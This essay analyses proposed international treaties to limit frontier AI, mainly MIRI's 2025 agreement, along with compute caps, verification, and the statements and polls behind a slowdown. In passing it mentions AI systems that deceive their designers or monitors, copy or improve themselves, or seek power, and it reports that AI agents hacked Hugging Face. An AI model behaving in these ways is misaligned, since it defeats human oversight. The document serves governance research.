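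The text had two obvious problems. It banned developing, possessing or using systems above the cap. By later estimates, that included OpenAI's GPT-4, which was already on sale and had taken more than 10^25 operations to train. The treaty would also enter into force once any two states had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. A cap on AI training, like the limits on CFCs, would achieve little unless the largest producers joined.

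Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, followed the ozone model more closely. Writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, they proposed a framework convention on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. A first protocol would sort AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a license. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop extreme-risk systems until adequate safeguards existed. A core group of countries could start without the others. The paper outlines the convention and lists a model text among the next steps.

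*International Agreements on AI Safety*, the 2025 review of such proposals, recommends a conditional treaty. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments would find this much easier to sign than a ban, because development could continue until auditors found a danger. But the treaty would work only if auditors found dangers in time, and their tests are still unreliable.

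Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, reject this approach for that reason. They want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, since controlling one that already exists would require much more intrusive monitoring. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, is the most detailed of these texts. MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026. A closely related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft says that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

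The comparison below covers the three proposals written out as treaty articles.

| Subject | Miotti, 2023 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | MIRI's agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent human-level AI and superintelligence until states can control them | Prevent superintelligence | The same |
| Training thresholds | Ban above 10^24 operations, regulation above 10^21 | Ban above 10^24, advance review above 10^22 | The same |
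| Verification | States report their hardware, and later talks settle inspections | An agency monitors large groups of chips and can inspect suspected sites | Similar, but the United States and China also verify independently |
| Institution | Left to later talks | An agency with a 15-member council that decides mostly by majority | A technical body under a council of the United States and China, each with a veto |
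| Non-parties | No article | No access to AI chips; sanctions and, as a last resort, force | The same |
| Exit | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, during which the state gives up its large chip clusters | The same |

The last two differ most in who decides. The book's version gives 15 states a vote each, while MIRI's agreement lets either Washington or Beijing block almost anything. MIRI's arrangement is more realistic, since neither government is likely to let other countries outvote it on this subject. But it brings back the consensus rule that has held up the talks on autonomous weapons.

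### The fifteen articles

The preamble and Article I of MIRI's agreement follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), in which nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on their weapons or help others obtain them. Article I goes further by barring parties from building superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory do so, and by requiring them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders.

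Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the article adds a presumption that any unauthorized development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes the prohibition enforceable, but its effect depends almost entirely on those limits.

Article III creates the two-member council and the technical body. The MIRI researchers compare the council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", but the NPT has no such board. They seem to mean the IAEA's board, which has 35 members and is therefore a weak precedent for a council of two.

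Article IV bans training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or training an existing model further with more than 10^23. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. Both an American and a Chinese inspector must then approve the run in writing. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop a medium-sized project at an American university, and an American inspector could stop one at a Chinese university. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

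The researchers describe the 10^24 cap as slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24. This description understates how strict the cap is. MIRI notes that around 30 models had exceeded 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The agreement would therefore limit new models to less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, although people could keep using existing models.

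Articles V to VII control hardware. Within 120 days of entry into force, states must find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and move it to a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners retain ownership of their chips, whereas the American consultants of 1946 wanted an international authority to own the dangerous plants. Inspectors track new chips from the factory onward, and states refuse by default to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off.

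The 120-day deadline conflicts with the researchers' own timetable. In an appendix, they expect states to register clusters of 100 H100s by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. A government that followed that timetable would still breach Article V. Negotiators could easily fix this, but governments find mistakes like it when they have to defend a text.

Articles VIII and IX, which restrict research, are probably the hardest to accept. States would control or prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, that spreads training across many small sites, or that improves AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. The researchers call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but they argue that a limit on computation alone would gradually stop working. They also cite a 1946 US law that made information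 about nuclear weapons secret by default, but note that US courts have never settled whether applying this secrecy to private citizens is constitutional.

To enforce the research ban, officials would interview scientists, monitor their employment and place auditors in some organizations. The researchers estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number for an intelligence agency. Under the book's version, officials would also monitor scientists' whereabouts, a measure that MIRI's agreement sensibly leaves out.

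Under Article X, states share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. They can also request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. This procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but is weaker. The convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it, whereas Article X requires approval from both council members, the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on spying, as it already does.

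Article XI gives a state five days to explain suspicious activity. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it is a party to the agreement. Sanctions and visa bans normally come first, but governments may go on to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. Other parties promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The council reviews each action afterward, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

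The argument for Article XII is that states fearing for their survival would attack anyway, so the treaty might as well require them to explain the attack publicly, limit its targets and end it once the danger has passed. A clear threat of attack may also deter cheating. But the article relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not count a data center as an armed attack. States outside the council would also give two great powers advance permission to bomb them on disputed evidence.

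Article XIII lets the technical body test new models. Article XIV requires a review conference every three years, using wording from the NPT, but only the council can amend the agreement. Every other party would be bound by whatever the United States and China agreed, without ratifying it. Article XV covers withdrawal. None of the fifteen articles explains how states join or when the agreement enters into force, although several deadlines run from that date.

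### The price of the agreement

The MIRI researchers concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI. It would also impose costs on companies and financial markets, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they regard even a 10 percent chance of that as unacceptable. They also think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more than the agreement would, since a handful of people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made.

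Readers who put the chance of extinction far lower will think a halt demands much too great a sacrifice, and better drafting cannot settle that disagreement. The researchers point out that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, misuse and military instability. Those benefits may attract other supporters, but few people worried mainly about jobs would want to ban research or authorize air strikes.

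A freeze would also require China to give up less than the United States, because China is behind. It is therefore more likely to fall within China's win-set, in Putnam's terms, than within the American one, at least until American officials fear the technology more than losing their lead.

### How a fixed threshold ages

A cap on operations limits the computation used in training, but better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *C* operations after *t* years achieves what would have taken *C* × *g*^*t* operations at the start.

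If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they will be 27 times as efficient after three years. A run at the cap of 10^24 operations would then achieve what originally took 2.7 × 10^25. The cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 operations to remain as strict as it was on the first day.

The threefold rate is an assumption that MIRI's agreement takes from a 2024 study of past progress by Ho and colleagues. The future rate could differ, and the result changes greatly with the rate, as the three-year calculation below shows.

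| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | What a run at the 10^24 cap could match | Cap needed to stay equally strict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 times | 1.3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^21 |

The lower threshold also becomes less effective over time, and this may matter more. At the threefold rate, after a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would match what a run of 10^24 could achieve when the treaty was signed. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, and the agreement lets people own that many without supervision. Anyone with half a million dollars could then get results, unobserved, that the treaty originally put off limits.

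This is the best argument for restricting research. If a research ban cut the yearly efficiency gain to, say, 1.3 times, a training run at the cap after three years would match only what a run of about 2.2 × 10^24 operations could do at the start. But progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A model can also perform better by using more computation when answering, which a training cap does not count.

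All three drafts allow for lower thresholds, but none lowers them automatically. Miotti's draft provides for a yearly conference in Geneva but doesn't specify how it would make decisions. Under MIRI's agreement, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. The Montreal Protocol handled a similar problem better, because a qualified majority could tighten its limits. If two great powers insist on a veto, they could agree at the outset that the cap falls every year unless both vote to keep it, so that a veto would lead to the stricter limit.

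Preparing a treaty text in advance is also less useful if the text goes out of date. The IAEA's accident guidelines had lost little of their value when the Chernobyl accident happened a year or two later. But if governments took up the 2025 draft in late 2028 without changing its numbers, the cap would, at the same threefold rate, be 27 times as permissive by the time the treaty began. Someone therefore has to keep revising a prepared AI treaty, or leave the numbers to an annex that negotiators fill in at the last moment.

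### What inspectors could check

Verification depends on AI chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power, and can be made by only a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The comparison below shows how the MIRI researchers judged the main tasks in 2025.

| Task | Readiness |
|---|---|
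| Find data centers with 10,000 or more H100s | Probably possible now, using satellite images, power use and sales records |
| Find clusters of about 1,000 | Unclear |
| Find clusters of under 100 | Probably difficult |
| Confirm that chips are switched off | Possible now with inspectors on site |
| Tell the training of a new model from the use of an old one | Feasible with inspectors on site; slow connections between chips can prevent large-scale training |
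| Monitor chips remotely, against a capable state | Two to five years of development |
| Check that a finished model is not doing banned research | Unclear, and harder as models improve |
| Detect small research projects | Unreliable; depends on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers |

The verification methods that are ready to use are mostly old, such as inspectors, cameras, seals and satellites. They could support a freeze on the largest training runs fairly soon. They are less convincing against a government determined to hide a smaller project, especially since smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. These judgments come from people who want a treaty and who still list pilot tests of verification as work to be done.

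A 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues estimated that remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop. A year later, the MIRI researchers knew of no significant progress and thought it would still take that long. They hoped owners could then add the mechanisms to existing chips within another year or two. Until that happens, inspectors would need continuous access to the buildings housing the chips, including military ones. Governments would resist this as strongly as Khrushchev resisted inspections for a test ban.

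Their most outdated judgment is about finished models. They thought the problem was manageable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That is no longer a safe assumption, so a treaty that allows existing models to stay in use would now need a good way to keep them from contributing.

Research on verification is the most useful preparation still to be done, because it would help with almost any agreement, including one much weaker than MIRI's. American and Chinese engineers could jointly study which limits on AI are verifiable before politicians argue over them. Scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs did this for a nuclear test ban in 1958.

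### When the limits would end

MIRI's agreement has unlimited duration. Its commentary suggests when states might lift the restrictions, for example after alignment research (work on making AI reliably pursue intended goals) has succeeded for years, but no article contains such a condition. Miotti's proposal does include a condition, though a vague one. A future agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

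In a July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke studied earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most deal only with a state that wants to leave early.

Finke compared several conditions, and each has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to how dangerous AI will be by then. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might refuse to be bound by it. A long period without AI accidents would prove little, because the treaty would have kept the most dangerous systems from existing. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause accidents on purpose.

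The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The paper adapts this idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone, which left limits for later, by having governments impose the limits first and postpone the terms for lifting them.

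Five-year limits are much easier to approve at home than permanent ones, so they could widen several governments' win-sets. But an extension needs agreement, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to expire. Companies could also prepare to resume development. It would be safer to continue the limits for a fixed period unless a large majority voted to end them, though some states would then hesitate to sign.

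The withdrawal terms involve a similar trade-off. All three drafts allow a state to leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The NPT uses the same formula, and the 1963 test ban uses a very similar one. MIRI's agreement requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must disable or hand over its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. This removes most of the incentive to leave, as intended, but it also gives a legislature a strong reason to reject the agreement.

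Finke suggests letting members withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a major AI data center so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty began to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. This would reassure a government worried about outsiders, but the treaty would give members little security if any of them could leave that quickly.

### The convention that states negotiated

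Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Negotiations began in 2022 and included the European Union and eleven non-member states, among them the United States, Canada and Japan. The Council adopted the convention in May 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union were among those that signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024.

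The convention requires states to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have ways to assess risks and must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates. The convention sets no compute threshold and provides for no inspectors. It excludes national defense and most research on systems not yet in use, and states need not apply it to activities protecting national security. It would therefore barely affect a military laboratory developing superintelligence. Each government can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private companies or address their risks in some other suitable way.

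These exceptions fairly indicate what the negotiating governments could accept in 2024. The convention's closest provision to the researchers' drafts requires each state to consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to that state.

The convention still has wording that dozens of governments have examined, which the drafts lack. MIRI's agreement takes its definition of AI from an American whistleblower bill, and the researchers worry that the definition might cover spellcheckers. A future negotiator would do better to start with the convention's definition. That would not be enough on its own, because China took no part in the talks and a treaty on superintelligence must define more than AI in general.

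### Texts that nobody asked for

The main objection to the drafts is that no major power wants them. Singapore has proposed a UN convention on AI, but neither the United States nor China has asked for a text like MIRI's. MIRI's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that the political will did not yet exist. But they argue that many policies lack support "right up until" they suddenly gain it, and that a crisis, a near miss or a public movement could change leaders' minds. They want measures ready if that happens.

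The reply is partly reasonable, as Chernobyl showed. But the 1986 conventions required little, and experts from both superpowers had worked on the guidelines behind them. All four people who wrote MIRI's agreement work at one American institute. They have considered the other side more carefully than the Americans did in 1946, since their text gives China the same veto as the United States and lets each side rely on its own intelligence. They still do not know what China would object to, and only Chinese officials or experts can tell them.

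A crisis might also make governments willing to accept much less than a halt. The researchers address this possibility in an appendix, which describes six stages they call hypothetical. In the first two, the United States and China promise not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, set up secure channels between officials, and notify each other of large training runs. They test verification and negotiate limits only in later stages.

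Leaders could most plausibly accept the early stages soon after a serious accident, but these exist only as lists of measures. The agreement that has been drafted as a full treaty is the one governments are least likely to sign. A short text on notifying other states of AI accidents and large training runs could borrow much of its structure from the 1986 conventions. It would do far less to prevent superintelligence than the drafted treaty, but officials could start debating its wording now.

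## Building elite consensus and public support for an AI agreement

A complete draft treaty is of little use while no major power wants it. Between 2023 and 2026, scientists, former officials, company leaders and campaigners tried to change that, mostly through open letters and unofficial talks. They largely came to agree that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but much less on what governments should do about it. The loose wording of several joint statements hides this disagreement.

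### Scientists and former officials

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a track-two series, have brought Western and Chinese researchers together since October 2023. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or unduly increase its own power. No system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. And no system should be able to keep misleading its designers about whether it could do any of these things.

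The scientists accepted that nobody yet had tests good enough to tell when a system had crossed one of these lines. In Venice that September, they called for independent research on verification and for agreements between states on preparing for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they were still asking for red lines that governments could verify.

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives governments a common account of the evidence. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers. A second edition followed in February 2026. The experts deliberately recommend no policies, which makes the report easier for governments with different aims to accept. For the ozone layer, however, experts first assessed the science and then also compared what different controls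 would achieve. AI policy seems to lack a similar joint study of what a compute cap, compulsory tests or a pause would achieve.

Former politicians joined the scientists in September 2025. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reports more than 200 prominent signatories, including nine former heads of state or ministers, and 70 organizations. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit AI uses and behaviors that everyone considers too dangerous, and to enforce the prohibitions. The announcement did not name any of these uses or behaviors.

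The campaign's deadline resembled the one Lloyd Axworthy set for a landmine treaty, but Axworthy was a foreign minister who could host the signing. No government took on that role for AI red lines. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

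In July 2026, more than 200 Nobel laureates, AI experts, nuclear specialists and religious leaders met at the Vatican and adopted the Rome Declaration, which is more specific than the Global Call (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026). They opposed fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt the systems. They also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and asked governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI possible through shared verification and evaluations. They did not define "reckless" or say when a slowdown should begin.

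The laureates' demands were considerably firmer than those of a similar assembly in Chicago a year earlier, which had called for more dialogue on military AI. But Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security research group, thought the declaration's practical value would depend on governments turning its principles into rules (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The laureates made this harder by also demanding the elimination of all nuclear weapons, because a nuclear-armed government that liked the section on AI in nuclear command could not endorse the whole text. A separate page on AI in nuclear command would have been more useful to a sympathetic official.

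### What American and Chinese experts proposed

The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run a narrower track-two dialogue on AI and national security. It has met 14 times since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Participants realized early on that they lacked shared definitions of important terms (Brookings, 2025). In August 2024 they published a glossary, which they have since expanded twice. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains two sets of definitions, one by each country's experts. Treaty drafters would need a single set, but they could use the glossary to find words that the two sides define differently.

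Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, went further in September 2026. Each wrote recommendations, which Brookings published together as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Baptista and Chen (2026) described both sets for Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed red lines to stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wanted the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, since each could otherwise use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. Both experts focused mainly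 on who makes the decision, so their rules on nuclear command would apparently still let a person order an attack.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an AI system had acted by accident or without authority. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She said nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. A new hotline would have the same problem unless Beijing authorized someone in advance to answer.

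Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Both would give up fairly little by accepting them, because the proposals would not slow AI development, but for the same reason they would do little about superintelligence. American experts also disagree about what official talks should aim for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that place some constraints on both countries' AI, with the analyst Paul Triolo, who expects talks to produce at most a way to manage crises.

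Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a project announced in November 2026, seeks measures on AI and nuclear weapons that both Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept. American treaty drafters have mostly left open the question of which measures those are. In Putnam's terms, the researchers are looking for the overlap between win-sets before anyone writes a treaty.

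### The companies

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatures that day (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 within a week. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the full text and many signatories' comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

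The signatories agreed that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They did not specify the tools, what would justify using them, or who would decide.

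This left much open, and the signatories' comments differed on whether AI development should slow or stop. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that survival required coordinating to slow down. Another colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or an indefinite ban. A fourth OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

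Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording was too soft. He pointed out that a reader could take "address emerging risks" to mean dealing with today's security failures, while a signatory could take it to mean preventing human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because people who disagree about slowing down can still agree to prepare for it. Mowshowitz has the better argument for now, since a pause, a slowdown and a ban would all need ways to verify what companies are doing. Once those methods exist, the signatories will have to settle what they left open, and some will probably withdraw their support.

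The signatories were unusually senior, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count that about 10 percent of employees at Anthropic had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google.

Amodei went further in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and had already said in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Companies can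 admit evaluators without waiting for their competitors, but a company that slows down alone could lose customers and staff.

Not every company leader agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, since Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns. His example is some evidence that companies can restrain themselves, but it doesn't remove the worry that a less careful competitor will go ahead. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said early in 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. Nvidia would lose sales if governments limited the number of chips used for AI, though this does not make Huang wrong about the risk.

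Critics suspect self-interest on the other side too, with companies either advertising how powerful their products are or seeking rules that would keep out smaller competitors. O'Callahan (2026) replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed because he agreed with the statement and that the other signatories he knew were sincere. That is believable, but sincere employees can work for companies with commercial motives. Such motives need not spoil an agreement. DuPont supported the ozone agreement, for example, but it could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas AI companies have nothing comparable to sell in place of more capable AI.

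Some employees wanted a different limit. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist American military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A company could meet their demand without slowing the training of its next model.

### Campaigns for a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in the fall of 2025, asks for much more. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It does not specify how large a majority of scientists would count as a consensus, how anyone would measure public support, or who would enforce the ban.

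Andrea Miotti, whose 2023 draft treaty proposed a compute cap, now leads ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In June 2026, he proposed in the online magazine Persuasion that the United States first adopt a ban at home and then build an international agreement. Members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He considers this urgent because technical progress could make monitoring impossible within years.

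Miotti argues that the coalition for a ban is broader than many people realize. Signatories of the 2025 statement included Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Miotti also counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers, but describes them as calling for "binding limits, up to" a ban. Some may therefore want only limits, and far fewer than 150 might vote for a ban.

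### One danger, several remedies

The statements look more alike when people quote only their warnings. The comparison below leaves the warnings out.

| Statement | What would have to stop | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines agreed in Beijing, 2024 | Any AI that could do one of the five forbidden things | How to test for this |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Uses and behaviors that governments choose to prohibit | Which ones |
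| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Who decides when the conditions for lifting the ban are met |
| Rome Declaration, 2026 | Fully automated self-improvement that nobody can monitor and halt | When a wider slowdown should start, and how much to slow down |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing yet | Whether and when to slow down, and who decides |

Suppose a company has an AI system that designs its own successor, and its engineers can watch the process and stop it at any time. The Rome Declaration would allow the company to continue. The Beijing red lines would require explicit human approval and help for each improvement. The Statement on Superintelligence would require the company to stop if the successor was a step toward superintelligence. The employees' statement would not affect the company until governments had developed the tools and decided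 to use them.

People who support one of these remedies could reasonably oppose another. Someone who trusts monitoring may think a ban needlessly delays new medicines, while someone who expects a superintelligence to deceive its monitors will think the Rome condition permits something reckless. Models helped narrow a similar disagreement over ozone, but nobody can yet calculate how much a given limit on AI would reduce the danger.

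### What the polls measured

Polls show plenty of concern about AI, but pollsters have seldom asked directly about a treaty. The table below compares surveys by Gallup, the Pew Research Center, YouGov (for ControlAI), Ipsos and the Future of Life Institute.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should developers have to prove AI safe before release? Should the law ban AI smarter than humans? | 87 percent yes to the first, 60 percent to the second |
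| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80 percent for rules, 9 percent for speed |
| Pew, spring 2025 | About 30,000 adults in 25 countries, not including China | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | Median of 34 percent more concerned, 16 percent more excited |
| Future of Life Institute, fall 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should developers create superhuman AI? | 64 percent said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
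| Ipsos, 2024 | Online samples in 32 countries | Do AI products have more benefits than drawbacks? | 83 percent yes in China, 39 percent in the United States |

The British poll is the most informative because YouGov asked the same people about two remedies. Support for a ban was 27 percentage points lower than for requiring proof of safety before release, although a majority favored both. The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64 percent combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once it was safe, so a government cannot tell from it which treaty these people would support.

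Only Gallup's question mentioned a downside, and a mild one. No pollster asked whether respondents would accept a ban if it slowed medical progress or if China might cheat. If Downs was right about costs, these majorities could shrink during a ratification debate. The polls also do not show how many people would change their vote over AI.

The Chinese result is hard to interpret. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is wealthier and more urban than the country as a whole. People can also like AI products and still want limits on superintelligence. In any case, the Chinese government would mainly need the approval of people inside the party, the ministries and the armed forces, whom these polls do not reach.

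### Which messages persuade people

Very few published experiments test which messages increase support for an AI treaty. The most relevant are three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

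This finding weakens the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and disinformation. It also suggests that campaigners would reach more people by starting with harms that are already visible. But more worry does not necessarily mean more support for a treaty, and people who read headlines in an experiment don't hear the replies that opponents would make in a real campaign.

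A better test would randomly assign people to read about the same treaty with different reasons for it, such as extinction, lost jobs or an accidental war. Some would also read the strongest argument against it, probably that China would cheat. Researchers could then ask everyone whether they supported the treaty, both immediately and a month later. This would cost little compared with a campaign, and campaigners could do it before the next accident alarms the public about AI.

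### The people who sign do not negotiate

Signing an open letter is easy, and almost none of the signatories can commit a government. Clarke called the employees' request to the US government "vague". A critic could reasonably say that the statements mostly record the opinions of people who were already worried.

There is a stronger case that track-two dialogues influence governments, because some participants know the officials who will negotiate. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue could explore issues before governments had fully developed their positions. Its participants had agreed that it was important to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in November 2024. The experts may well have helped, but both governments had obvious reasons to endorse the principle anyway, and doing so committed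 them to very little.

Open letters can at least spread a phrase. Within weeks of the employees' statement, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to discuss the statement's idea in the official talks that September. The American and Chinese governments then agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) pointed out that these measures would not restrain AI development and included no means of verification or enforcement. The statement therefore helped get the employees' idea discussed but did not produce the international effort they asked for.

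Company leaders are a partial exception to the objection. They cannot negotiate a treaty, but they can lobby against one, and a legislature is more likely to approve a treaty that the regulated industry accepts. Publicly supporting a slowdown would also make it awkward for them to oppose a specific proposal later. These benefits depend on the leaders endorsing a specific measure. DuPont backed a limit on worldwide emissions before the Montreal conference, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed only the development of tools.

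### Alarm can strengthen the other side

Alarming messages may also create opponents. Americans could start to see an AI treaty as one party's cause, as happened with the pandemic agreement when Republican senators opposed it. Mowshowitz reports that some people already call any preparation for cooperation on AI "international tyranny".

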